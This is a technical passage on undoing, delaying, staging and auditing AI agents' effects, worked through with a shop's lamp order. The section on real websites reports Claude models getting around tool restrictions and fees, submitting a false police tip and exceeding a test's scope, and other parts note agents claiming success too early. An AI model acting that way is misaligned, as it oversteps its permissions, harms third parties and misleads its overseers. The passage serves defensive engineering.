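Zhai and colleagues prove that no other cut-off point costs less than theirs, but undoing selected steps can be cheaper. If the shop books the courier before charging the card, as it should when cancellation is free, the payment comes after the conflict. The method would then refund the 120 dollars and charge the card again, which costs the shop 3 dollars, even though the payment doesn't depend on the address. If a saga's record shows which steps depend on each other, the host can cancel only the van.

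### Checking whether the undo worked

After an undo, an agent may wrongly report that it has restored everything, or that the data is gone for good. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Task-State Governance* that agents often report success too early because they treat finishing their steps as proof that the data changed. In their system, TaskVM, a separate program inspects the current screen before it accepts a task as complete. It checks both what the user wanted to change and what the user wanted to leave alone.

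An undo needs the same two checks. After releasing the lamp, the host should read the stock count again and confirm that other customers' purchases are still in the records. The host can't tell from these checks whether an outsider saw the earlier state.

Yang and colleagues also compared TaskVM with a chat interface in a study of 37 people. Both interfaces replayed the same actions, but participants felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM and trusted it more. These results are evidence about how people perceive such an interface, not about whether more undo actions succeed.

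An agent can also give up too soon on restoring the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a simple web form, closed the browser tab without saving and tried two ways to recover the text. Opening the same address gave an empty form in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Reopening the closed tab brought back the full text in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. An agent that tried only the address in Firefox would report that the text was lost, and a user who believed it might retype the text or, worse, close the browser. In their tests, restarting Chromium or Firefox did lose the text.

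The host should therefore check a claim that data "cannot be recovered", just as it would check a claim that data was "restored". If a customer database has been deleted, the host should stop the agent from making further changes until someone who knows the backups has checked them.

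## What can be done about effects that cannot be undone?

No undo command can help once a stranger has read a customer's address, so the shop has to catch the mistake before the email goes out. Database engineers faced the same problem decades ago and dealt with it by delaying actions that could not be undone.

### How databases handle actions that nobody can undo

A database can't undo what Gray called a "real" action, such as paying out cash, so it has to put that action off until the transaction commits. At a cash machine, this works as follows:

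1. A customer asks for 100 dollars. The system deducts the money from the account and notes in its log that the machine should pay out 100 dollars, but the machine doesn't pay yet.
2. If the transaction fails, the system restores the balance and ignores the note.
3. If the transaction commits, the system acts on the note and the machine pays.
4. Each note has a number. If the system crashes and reads its log again, it uses the number to discard a payout that has already happened.

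Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth and followed back to the entrance. A log similarly makes it possible to retrace an agent's actions, but some of their effects can't be undone.

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes a similar difficulty, called the output commit problem, in groups of programs that exchange messages. These programs recover from a crash by returning to a saved state. If one program goes back to a time before it sent a message, the program that received the message has to go back too. But the system can't roll back a printer that has printed a character or a customer who has read an email. So before it releases any output, the system must make sure it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails later.

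Suppose the order desk's host saves its state at 14:00, emails the customer at 14:05 and crashes at 14:06. When it restarts from the 14:00 state, it has no record of the email, and the agent may write another one with a different delivery date. Under the output commit rule, the host would save the conversation and the finished email before sending the email. It would also save each incoming message before acting on it, because the sender may not resend it. Saving first delays each output.

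This rule protects the shop from a host that loses its records, but not from a wrong decision. For example, a host could save its decision to send an address to the wrong person, as the rule requires, and the address would still go to that person. Gray's method helps a little more because a transaction can fail a check before it commits, but someone has to write a check that finds the error.

### Where the database analogy fails

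Delay and undo work well in a database because four things are normally true:

- The system knows which records a transaction has changed, and controls all of them.
- Every change has a known inverse, usually the old value in the log.
- After a crash, the system can repeat its steps exactly. Elnozahy and colleagues describe methods that log every unpredictable event, such as an incoming message, so that a program given the same events does the same thing again.
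- Other users can't see a change until it commits.

Few of these hold for effects in the world:

| Effect | All changes within reach? | Known inverse? | Exact repetition? | Do observers wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger reads a customer's address | No, the stranger may have copied it | None | A rerun may send it to somebody else | No |
| A customer takes a day off because an email gave the wrong delivery date | No, the lost day is outside any database | A correction, which comes too late | A rerun may give a third date | No |
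| A payment settles between banks | Mostly, in the banks' records | A refund, if the recipient can and will pay | Only if the host has fixed the key and the amount | Not after settlement |
| A van collects the lamp | No | The van can return the lamp, but the driver's time is gone | A rerun may send a second van | No |
| The police receive a false report | No, it may change what detectives believe | A withdrawal, which detectives may doubt | A rerun may accuse somebody else | Only if someone screens reports first |

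The payment is most like a database change because banks keep ledgers and have procedures for returning money. Leaked secrets vary in how easily they can be replaced. A shop can replace a password that an agent has leaked, but a customer can't easily replace a home address. Replacing the password prevents harm unless somebody has already used the old one.

The shop can meet only one of the four conditions by itself, that the steps repeat exactly after a crash. It can do this with durable execution, which saves the model's responses. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) drop this condition. Their transactions may take different steps on each run, as long as the committed result passes its checks. They also point out that agents discover what they need as they work, so the system often can't tell in advance which data a task will touch. Their system analyses data in a private workspace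 and discards failed attempts. Discarding them works because nobody outside has seen them, which is seldom true of an order desk's attempts.

### How far apologies and refunds go

Commerce doesn't meet these conditions either, but it still works. When shops send the wrong lamp or bill the wrong amount, they apologise and compensate the customer. Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM*, gave an extreme example of compensation: after firing a missile, one could "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". Gray gave the example of a travel agent whose customers often cancel their trips. The agent has to cancel each booking separately, and if no program can handle a cancellation, the system can at least send a person a request for help.

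For many mistakes at the order desk, an apology is good enough. Suppose one in 500 of its 10,000 daily confirmation emails gives the wrong delivery date. Sending twenty apologies, each with a 10-dollar voucher, would cost 200 dollars a day, which is probably less than paying people to check every email.

But if a violent former partner has learned a customer's new address, a voucher doesn't undo that. The person harmed may also have no dealings with the shop, like someone falsely accused of a crime in a report. The shop also can't apologise for a mistake it doesn't know about.

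Agents also make mistakes in bulk. An employee who misreads the delivery timetable may get a few dates wrong before a colleague notices, but an agent could send all 10,000 confirmations with the wrong date. The vouchers would then cost $100,000.

### What agents have done on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

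The best-documented case appears in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

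The website's spam filter therefore kept the tip from detectives. Without the filter, they could have spent weeks on a false lead, and a message from Anthropic 81 days later would not have given them back the time. The delay also shows why a host should keep a list of everything its agents submit to outsiders and have someone review it regularly.

In another case Fortune mentions, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Giving the model a tool that can fill in a form but can't submit it takes that decision away from the model, which an instruction to stop doesn't do. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A restriction therefore has to cover every tool that could produce the same effect, or the agent may find another route.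 Anthropic chose a very broad restriction, cutting off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

These cases don't show how often agents do such things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate, but for unusual conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. The figure also counts actions outside the scope of the test whether or not anyone could reverse them, so a shop can't use it to estimate how often an agent handling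 ordinary orders will do something irreversible.

### Ways to hold an effect back

The shop has several ways to delay or limit an effect while it can still prevent the damage:

| Remedy | At the order desk | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | The agent writes the email, but only an employee can send it | Mistakes the employee overlooks |
| Delayed sending | The mail server holds each email for 10 minutes | Mistakes that come to light later |
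| Soft deletion | The database hides a deleted customer record and erases it after 30 days | Damage done while the record is hidden |
| Small limits | The agent may refund up to 200 dollars at a time, ten times an hour | Losses of up to 2,000 dollars an hour |
| Staging | Outward effects wait in a queue until software has checked the whole order | Anything the check doesn't cover |
| Approval | An employee has to confirm any charge above 200 dollars | Anything the employee approves without reading |

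Drafts fit a stateless protocol well. The mail server can store the draft and return a handle, which an employee can use to send the message the next day. This protects the shop only if the agent has no permission to send. If its account can also call `send_email`, the agent can skip the draft and send the message itself.

The right length for a delay depends on how quickly mistakes are discovered. Ten minutes is enough if the courier usually refuses an order within five. A delay won't help with a wrong address that only the customer would notice, because the customer has to receive the email first.

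Limits work best when they are based on the task. The order desk handles more than 400 orders in an average hour, so a cap on the number of charges would have to be so high that it would barely restrain a faulty agent. A rule that allows one charge per order, up to the order's total, is much tighter and doesn't block any correct order.

### Staging a whole task

These remedies mostly deal with one call at a time, but a call can look harmless until somebody compares it with earlier ones. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe software that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction:

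1. The agent works on a shadow copy of the files. It can read its own changes there, but they don't affect the real files.
2. Messages, network requests and other outward effects go into a queue. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results it draws on, the permission it needs and an idempotency key.
3. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks the file changes, the queue and the permissions together.
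4. If everything passes, Cordon updates the real files and releases the queue. If the check fails, it discards both. If an action needs a person's approval, Cordon holds it until the person decides.

In Cordon's main example, an agent investigates a service failure. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each of these calls is normal. Cordon records that the message draws on the summary and the summary on the logs, so it can stop a message that might disclose the key, even if it no longer appears word for word. Cordon could use the same kind of record to enforce the earlier rule about emailing receipts after reading private customer data. It works at the point where the host passes on tool calls, so it doesn't need an MCP session to group them.

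After a crash, unreleased effects stay in the queue. Cordon resends a released effect only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it records the case for audit or compensation. Staging therefore doesn't solve the problem of lost replies, which begins when an effect leaves the queue.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. They combined five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting too many files, with nine types of existing defence:

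| Protection | Harmful effects stopped in time | Harmful effects that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45 |
| Existing types of defence | 14 | 31, of which the defences noticed 5 afterwards |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 |

In one workflow, a clean-up command deleted many files inside a folder where the agent had permission to work. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files, would allow this. Cordon counted the deletions in the shadow copy and discarded them because they exceeded its limit.

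The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Chen and colleagues tested each type of defence on only five workflows, and they used imitations instead of the actual products. They also built the workflows around the kinds of failure Cordon is meant to catch. All 45 workflows were risky, so software that blocked everything would have scored just as well. Two sets of ordinary tasks provide better evidence that Cordon doesn't block everything. On one, the agent scored 90 percent with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it, and on the other it scored 100 percent both ways.

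The average risky task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds under a fixed policy of approving every request, and 23.6 seconds under a policy of rejecting every request, because rejection ended some tasks early. About 12 of the 31.4 seconds were spent waiting for approval, and a real employee might take longer to respond.

In 15 trials, Cordon also restored files after a failed step without leaving any unwanted changes, and the agent could continue its work every time. Git's usual reset command left a median of 73 differences, and the agent couldn't continue in any trial. Adding a clean-up command raised the number of successful trials to 12. The other three failed because Git didn't restore the files' permissions.

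For the lamp order, the shadow copy would help much less. The prototype can copy files on the agent's own computer, but not a card processor's ledger or a courier's schedule, so nearly everything the agent does would have to go into the queue. Cordon also can't check the hidden effects of tools it doesn't support, so it either blocks those tools or records that they acted outside its control.

### When the agent needs a real reply

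A queued call hasn't run yet, so the agent doesn't have the service's answer. It can't write "your lamp will arrive on Friday" in an email until the courier has accepted the booking and named a day. If the booking stays in the queue until the end of the task, the agent has to leave a gap in the email for other software to fill. That works for a date, but not when the answer should change the plan, for example because the courier can't deliver until next month.

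The shop can release the order in parts instead:

1. The agent reserves the lamp, which it can easily reverse.
2. The payment server asks the card processor to hold 120 dollars without collecting it, a service that many processors offer.
3. The agent books the courier and gets a delivery date.
4. The payment server collects the 120 dollars.
5. The host checks the finished email against the booking and sends it.

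If the courier refuses, the shop releases the hold and avoids the refund fee in the earlier example, provided the processor charges only for completed payments. The hold is still an effect, because the customer can't spend that money in the meantime, but it ends if the shop does nothing. However, the host can no longer check the whole order before anything happens, because the courier already has the booking by the time the host checks the email.

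Atomix, another transaction system for agents, seems to make a similar distinction. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes it as separating an action's "atomic footprint" from its settlement.

### When something changes during the wait

An employee may approve an email at 14:02 that isn't sent until 14:12. If the customer changes the delivery address at 14:07, the approved email is wrong. The host can catch this by checking the order again just before releasing the email, but it needs a rule for which changes matter.

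The version check that Munjal recommends for retries would block the email even if a colleague had only added a note about gift wrapping. A more precise check tests the facts that make the action safe, such as the address, the delivery date and whether the customer has cancelled.

Zheng and colleagues compared these checks on 16 operations that agents perform on computer systems, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. Their benchmark, ShiftGuard, changes the data just before the agent's action takes effect. Some changes make the action unsafe and others are harmless.

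| Check before the action | Unsafe actions, of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | None |
| Read the data first, then act separately | 45.5% | Not reported |
| Block if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Block if the record's version has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Block if the facts behind the action have changed | 0% | 0% |

The percentages depend on the design of the test. Five of its 11 conditions (45.5 percent) made the action unsafe, so the first two methods failed every time they could. The percentages don't measure how often such changes happen in a real company.

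Reading before acting was as bad as not checking because the test made the change between the read and the action. The successful methods check and write in a single database operation, so nothing can change in between. An email can't be part of a database operation, but the host can lock the order record while it sends the message, so that an address change has to wait a second or two. The host can't lock records that belong to the courier.

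Testing the facts catches only the problems that the list of facts covers. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their list didn't cover, and the check missed all five. If the shop's list includes the customer's address but not their request to receive no emails, the host will send the message despite that request. A version check is safer when nobody is sure which facts matter, as long as the shop can tolerate more false alarms. It still misses changes in other records.

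The host software should supply the version number. In the test, 4.9 percent of decisions led to an unsafe action when the number came from the model's request, and none did when the host supplied the number it had recorded. One small model, Phi-4-mini, often wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the record had reached that number by the time the action ran. Models that copied the number correctly rarely or never had this problem.

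An approval can go out of date too. Cordon's rules tie each approval to one action, one destination and a limited time. So an employee's approval of the 14:02 email shouldn't cover a rewritten version or the same email sent to another address.

### When people approve without reading

Reading each of the shop's 10,000 daily confirmations for ten seconds would take about 28 hours a day, which is full-time work for three to four people. If one email in 500 is wrong, each of them would approve hundreds of correct ones between mistakes. Some will start to approve emails without reading them, and the log will still show that a person approved every one.

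Cordon's test can't show how serious this is, because its approvals came from a fixed policy, which in one version approved all 45 requests. Waghmare and Sufi's replay, which would have paused at about one in five tool calls, suggests that there could be many requests.

The shop can let software check routine emails against the order and ask an employee to approve only unusual ones, such as a message to an address that isn't on the customer's account. The approval request should show the recipient, the amount and anything the shop couldn't reverse, because a button marked "Approve step 4?" doesn't show what the employee would be approving.

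To find out whether employees read the requests, the shop can occasionally add deliberately wrong ones that its software will never release. If employees catch only six in ten, the shop should assume that about four in ten similar mistakes get through, and rely more on limits and delays.

For rare and serious actions, an employee can do the last step instead of the agent. If the agent finds signs that someone is using stolen cards, it can collect the order details and draft a report, but an employee should file it on the police website. The agent then needs no tool that can submit the form.

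## How can an agent's actions be traced across separate requests?

Before an employee can refund a charge or explain a leaked address, someone has to find the calls that caused it, and the records of those calls belong to several companies. MCP's July revision removed the session identifier from these calls, but it documents an optional alternative called trace context, a set of standard identifiers that programs pass to one another to mark separate operations as parts of one activity.

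### How one order becomes a tree

Trace context has three fields, and in MCP they travel in the `_meta` block of a request:

- `traceparent` identifies the whole activity, called a trace, and the operation that sent the request.
- `tracestate` holds extra identifiers for particular tracing products, in up to 32 entries.
- `baggage` holds any other data the application wants to pass along, such as an order number.

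A call to charge the card for the lamp could include this:

```
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e5b90a2d84f6eb3170d9a54c2e8f1-5a0d3c7e91b24f68-01",
  "baggage": "order=A-1001"
}
```

The W3C web standard *Trace Context* (2021) defines the four parts of `traceparent`. The first two digits are the version. The next 32 characters are the trace ID, which stays the same throughout the trace. The next 16 identify the caller's operation, and the final `01` means the caller may have recorded it.

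Engineers call each recorded operation a span. When the payment server receives the charge, it creates a span of its own and notes the caller's span as its parent. It then calls the card processor with the same trace ID, but puts its own span ID in place of the caller's. With shortened IDs, the charge produces these spans:

| Operation | Recorded by | Span | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process order A-1001 | Host | a1 | None |
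| Call `charge_card` | Host | b2 | a1 |
| Handle `charge_card` | Payment server | c3 | b2 |
| Take the payment | Card processor | d4 | c3 |

The reservation, the courier booking and the email also have a1 as their parent, so monitoring software can draw the whole order as a tree if it receives every service's spans. But the courier and the processor usually send their spans to their own monitoring systems. In that case, the shop can still give the trace ID to the courier's support staff, who can search their records for it.

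SEP-414, the proposal that added trace context to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, mainly settled the names of the fields. MCP normally requires a prefix on the names it reserves in `_meta`, but the C# kit and other software already used the plain names. According to the proposal, a kit that adopted a prefixed name would break traces. The fields remain optional, and developers still have to produce the spans. The Ruby kit, for example, guarantees only that the fields pass through unchanged, according to *Server Context* in its documentation.

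The maintainers also left it to the host to decide what one trace covers. If the host starts a new trace for every call, each tree contains only one call. The order desk should start one trace for each order. A server can't group calls by network connection instead, because Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) allows clients to mix unrelated requests on the same connection.

### Why a trace is not an audit trail

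Engineers can use incomplete traces to find slow or broken parts of a system, but an auditor who has to explain a particular charge needs a more complete record.

The caller supplies the identifiers, so a faulty or hostile host could put order A-1001's trace ID on an unrelated charge. W3C warns that attackers could make a public service's monitoring data useless by forging matching trace IDs. A service may also discard the incoming trace ID and start a new trace for privacy reasons, which splits the tree in two. The monitoring company OpenObserve lists other places where traces tend to break, including background jobs, message queues and proxies that strip headers. If the shop's mail server queues confirmations, the email may well be missing from the order's tree.

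Many systems also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the shop keeps one trace in 100, it will probably have none for an order that a customer disputes. If the host, the payment server and the processor each independently keep a random tenth of their spans, only one charge in 1,000 has a complete trace. The last part of `traceparent` can signal that the caller is recording, but W3C treats this as a recommendation that other services may ignore, for instance when they are overloaded.

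Even if the shop and all its partners recorded every span, the trace would describe requests rather than their effects. If the host's span for the charge ends in a timeout at 14:02:30 and the processor takes the money at 14:10, the span still shows a timeout. A span marked as successful shows only that the payment server returned a success, which may be wrong.

### What each identifier can join

The trace ID is one of several identifiers in the lamp order, and an auditor will usually need more than one of them.

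| Identifier | Example | What it joins | What it can't join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request ID | `7` | A reply and its request | A retry and the first attempt, because the retry has a new ID |
| Trace ID | `7c1e…e8f1` | Everything the host did for the order in one trace | The order and a refund in a later trace |
| User | The order desk's account | All calls under that account | Calls for the same order, if the account handles many |
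| Handle | `pay_77` | Later calls about the same payment | Attempts whose replies never arrived |
| Idempotency key | `A-1001/charge/1` | All attempts at one intended charge | The charge and its refund |
| Compensation's key | `A-1001/refund/1` | All attempts at one refund | The refund and the charge, unless a record links them |

The keys in this example all begin with the order number, so a person can guess that they belong together. Software shouldn't rely on the order number to link them, because an order may have two charges and one refund, and the number doesn't show which charge was refunded.

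The trace ID is also a poor idempotency key. Two deliberate charges in one order share a trace ID, so a payment server that used it to detect repeats would refuse the second charge. If the host crashes and starts a new trace when it resumes, the server would treat the retried charge as a new one.

### The effect log

The shop therefore needs an effect log, a durable record of each effect the agent attempted, its outcome and what the shop would need to reverse it. The host writes one entry before each call and another when it learns the outcome. The first entry for the lamp's charge might look like this:

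```
{"entry": 1, "time": "2026-12-04T14:02:00Z", "event": "intended",
 "key": "A-1001/charge/1", "attempt": 1,
 "tool": "charge_card", "server": "payments",
 "arguments": {"order": "A-1001", "amount_usd": 120, "card": "card_5"},
 "requested_by": "employee_17", "permission": "grant_204",
 "trace": "7c1e5b90a2d84f6eb3170d9a54c2e8f1",
 "undo": {"tool": "refund", "charge_key": "A-1001/charge/1"}}
```

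The `permission` field refers to grant 204, which authorized the charge, so the system that issues permissions has to keep that grant for as long as the shop keeps this entry. The `card` field refers to a stored card and doesn't contain its number.

Suppose the first attempt times out, the retry succeeds, and the courier then has no van. Leaving out the lamp's reservation and release, the log would contain these entries:

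| Entry | Time | Event | Key | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:00 | Intended | `A-1001/charge/1` | Charge 120 dollars, attempt 1 |
| 2 | 14:02:30 | Unknown | `A-1001/charge/1` | No reply to attempt 1 |
| 3 | 14:03:00 | Intended | `A-1001/charge/1` | Attempt 2, same arguments |
| 4 | 14:03:02 | Done | `A-1001/charge/1` | Payment `pay_77`, 120 dollars |
| 5 | 14:05:00 | Intended | `A-1001/courier/1` | Book a van |
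| 6 | 14:05:04 | Failed | `A-1001/courier/1` | The courier refused the booking |
| 7 | 14:05:10 | Intended | `A-1001/refund/1` | Refund `pay_77`, reversing `A-1001/charge/1` because of entry 6 |
| 8 | 14:05:12 | Done | `A-1001/refund/1` | Refund `ref_31`, 120 dollars |

The host has to save entry 1 before it sends the request. If it waited for the reply, a crash at 14:02:15 could leave the customer with a charge that the shop had no record of. Saving first has a smaller drawback, which is that the log will contain a charge that was never sent if the host crashes between the two steps. The host can safely resolve this by sending the request again with the same key, as long as the service still accepts the key.

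The host marks entry 2 "unknown". It should write "failed" only if the service confirms that the request had no effect and can't have one later. After a restart, the host should also treat any intention without a recorded outcome as "unknown".

The host adds entry 4 without changing entry 2, so an auditor can see that for about half a minute the shop didn't know whether the customer had paid. Entry 4 shows whether the customer paid but not which attempt took the money, because a service that recognises the key responds to a retry with the details of the original payment. If the exact time of the payment matters, the auditor can look up `pay_77` at the processor.

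Entry 7 identifies the charge it reverses. Without that link, an auditor would see a 120-dollar charge and a 120-dollar refund and would have to match them by amount, which doesn't work if a customer bought two lamps and returned one.

The host should copy outcomes from the services' replies and not from the model's closing message, since agents often report a task as completed after duplicating an action. Even so, the log contains only what the host was told. The shop should compare it every day with the processor's list of payments and look for three kinds of mismatch:

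- A payment without an entry may come from a call that bypassed the host, or from a late or repeated request.
- A "done" entry without a payment means that some service reported a success that didn't happen.
- An "unknown" entry with a payment needs a new entry that records the outcome.

### Why undo depends on what the host recorded first

Few researchers have built this kind of record into agents. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. They noted which operations each work covered:

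| Operation | Works that cover it |
|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 |
| Writing it | 200 |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 |
| Forgetting it | 66 |
| Rolling back | 27 |

They argue that rollback is rare partly because it requires an agent to record, when it acts, which stored information led to the action and how to reverse the result. Without that record, someone who later discovers that the information was wrong has no list of actions to repair. They also point out that well-known tests of agents, such as AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether the agent recorded a way to undo it.

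Suppose an attacker changes a customer's delivery address in the order desk's stored notes on Monday, and the shop finds out on Thursday. The shop can quickly delete the false address, but to find the orders it affected, it needs a log that links each booking to the note the agent relied on. The effect log above doesn't have this link, so the host should add a field with the identifiers of any stored notes the agent relied on when making the call.

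The figure of 27 is an estimate. When a second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first labels, the two agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as including rollback. The count also combines three abilities: restoring the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect in the outside world. A shop needs the last of these for a refund, and Ding and colleagues say it is rarer than the total suggests. Errors of this size would still leave the count far below 269. But the survey covers research, mostly recent preprints about agents with lasting memory, so it doesn't show how many companies can reverse what their agents do.

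### What each party's log can omit

The host's log is the fullest record of the order, but the shop shouldn't rely on it alone.

| Log | What it contains about the charge | What it can omit |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Both attempts, the timeout and the reason for the refund | Retries by other software below the host, and refunds that an employee makes on the processor's website |
| Gateway | Each request that passed through, the decision to allow it and any reply | Calls that took another route, and effects after the connection closed |
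| Payment server | Requests that arrived and its own calls to the processor | Requests that the network dropped or the gateway blocked |
| Card processor | The payment and the refund | Which agent or employee was behind them, and why |

Differences between these logs can show where requests were repeated or lost. If the host recorded one attempt and the gateway recorded three requests, some software between them is retrying. If the gateway allowed two requests and the payment server received one, the network probably lost the other. The investigator needs the idempotency key to match records across the logs, because each request has its own ID.

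A gateway can also change what happens to a call. IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration* describes how the company's ContextForge gateway traces the plugins that run inside it as well as the tool calls that pass through it. These traces can help an engineer work out why a call that the host sent never reached the server.

### What the NSA recommends

In its May 2026 security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency says that the MCP specification leaves audit requirements to developers, and that many implementations log nothing or only minimal operational data. The agency recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, plus a hash of the result where feasible. It also wants logs to make a sequence of actions traceable across sessions and to help detect repeated requests and authorization failures.

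The guidance cites the November 2025 revision, so it predates the removal of sessions. A company that follows the guidance must now connect actions through order numbers, keys or trace IDs. The July revision supplies a format for trace IDs but still doesn't require the audit records that the NSA found missing.

MCP still doesn't directly enforce idempotency, as the NSA noted. The agency says MCP leaves this to JSON-RPC (its message format) and to message queue specifications, so the client is responsible. But JSON-RPC has no rule against repeated effects, and the client can't prevent them unless the service recognises the client's idempotency keys.

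Another NSA recommendation would help with late commits. Partly to guard against delayed or duplicated messages, the agency advises developers to sign messages and include an expiry time and replay protection, which stops a server from accepting the same message twice. Suppose the host signs its request to charge the card with an expiry time of 14:04. If the processor checks that time immediately before taking the money, a request stuck in a queue until 14:10 has no effect. The host then knows the maximum delay, which it needs to check the outcome safely. Checking only when the request arrives would not be enough, because the request could then wait in the processor's own queue.

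Replay protection can also block legitimate retries, because a server that rejects any signed message it has seen before would reject an exact copy of the first request. The host should therefore sign each attempt as a new message and put the original idempotency key inside it.

### Records that outsiders can check

If a customer sues over a charge, the customer's lawyer may suspect that the shop has edited its log. A hash chain makes editing easier to detect. For each new entry, the host computes a hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash:

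```
hash_4 = H(entry_4, hash_3)
hash_5 = H(entry_5, hash_4)
```

If somebody changes the amount in entry 4, its hash changes and no longer matches the one recorded in entry 5. But a person who controls the whole log can recompute every later hash, making the altered chain look consistent. The shop can guard against this by sending its latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, once an hour. Any change to entries older than the last hash sent would then create a mismatch. The shop could still alter newer entries, and the chain can't reveal an action that the host never logged.

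A signed receipt helps if someone suspects that the shop made up an entry from the start. The payment server could return a short statement with the key, the amount, the payment identifier and the time, signed with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the statement came from the server, and the shop couldn't forge it.

A receipt's signature doesn't show that its statement is true. A receipt from the card processor is stronger evidence than one from the payment server, because the processor keeps the payment record. A receipt also can't show that nothing else happened. If the processor charged the customer twice, the shop could show one genuine receipt and withhold the other, so an outsider needs a complete list of payments from the processor. If a reply is lost, its receipt is lost too, although a retry with the same key can fetch another copy.

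Siddique proposes signed records made by a gateway that even its operator can't alter, and presents an open-source project called cMCP that produces them:

1. The gateway runs in a protected area of a processor chip, which shields its memory from the machine's operator.
2. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, of which program and which set of rules are running there.
3. The gateway checks each tool call against the rules and allows it, blocks it or removes part of it.
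4. It adds the decision to a protected chain of records and signs a summary that an outsider can check without contacting the operator.

In the lamp order, such a record could show the customer's lawyer that the gateway allowed one charge under a rule of one charge per order. It wouldn't show that the processor took the money, because cMCP doesn't yet cover the tool server's side of the call. An attestation also doesn't show that the rules were sensible. A host that can reach the payment server by another route can bypass the gateway.

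The chip is another weak point. Siddique acknowledges that researchers extracted signing keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems using equipment costing less than $1,000, though they needed physical access. The project is still a developer preview, and in July its developers were still working on publishing its records in a public log. Most shops would get more from a daily check against the payment processor's records, which needs no special hardware. Attested records make more sense when two companies' agents deal with each other and neither company trusts the other's logs.

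### Personal data, secrets and retention

A log detailed enough for a refund may contain a lot of private information. Following the NSA's advice to log exact parameters would put every customer's address in the shop's records, along with any password or access token that a tool takes as an argument. Anyone who could read the log could then use the token. The host should replace secrets with references before it writes an entry, as in the `card` field above.

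Trace context needs similar care because it goes to other companies. W3C prohibits personal data in `traceparent` and `tracestate`, but a company that receives several calls with the same random trace ID can still link them. The baggage field is riskier because developers can put anything in it and software may copy it between services. An order number is probably harmless, but a customer's email address isn't. The shop can have its gateway remove the baggage from requests that leave the company.

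A customer may later ask the shop to delete their data, which conflicts with a log that nobody can change. Ding and colleagues describe this conflict between permanent records and deletion as a structural problem. One way around it is to keep the personal data outside the chain:

1. The host stores the customer's address in an ordinary database, together with a long random number.
2. The log entry contains a hash of the address and the random number.
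3. When the customer asks for deletion, the shop deletes the address and the number. The chain still fits together, but nobody can recover the address from it.

Without the random number, somebody could hash every address in the country and look for a match. At ten million guesses a second, 100 million addresses would take ten seconds. The shop also has to delete the address from its backups and from any summaries or stored notes that the agent made from it, since deleting the original leaves these copies in place.

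The shop should keep different records for different lengths of time. Traces are useful for finding faults, and the shop can usually delete them after a few weeks. It has to keep the effect log for at least as long as customers can dispute a charge or ask for a refund, and accounting rules may require it to keep the payment records for years.

The European Union's AI Act also has logging rules for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. An agent that only processes lamp orders would normally fall outside this category, so these duties wouldn't apply to the order desk, regardless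 of when they take effect.

The date matters to a company whose agent also decides who may pay in instalments, which could count as assessing creditworthiness. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for such uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The company should confirm the current date with a lawyer, but it has little reason to wait to start logging, because an agent can't recreate missing entries afterwards.
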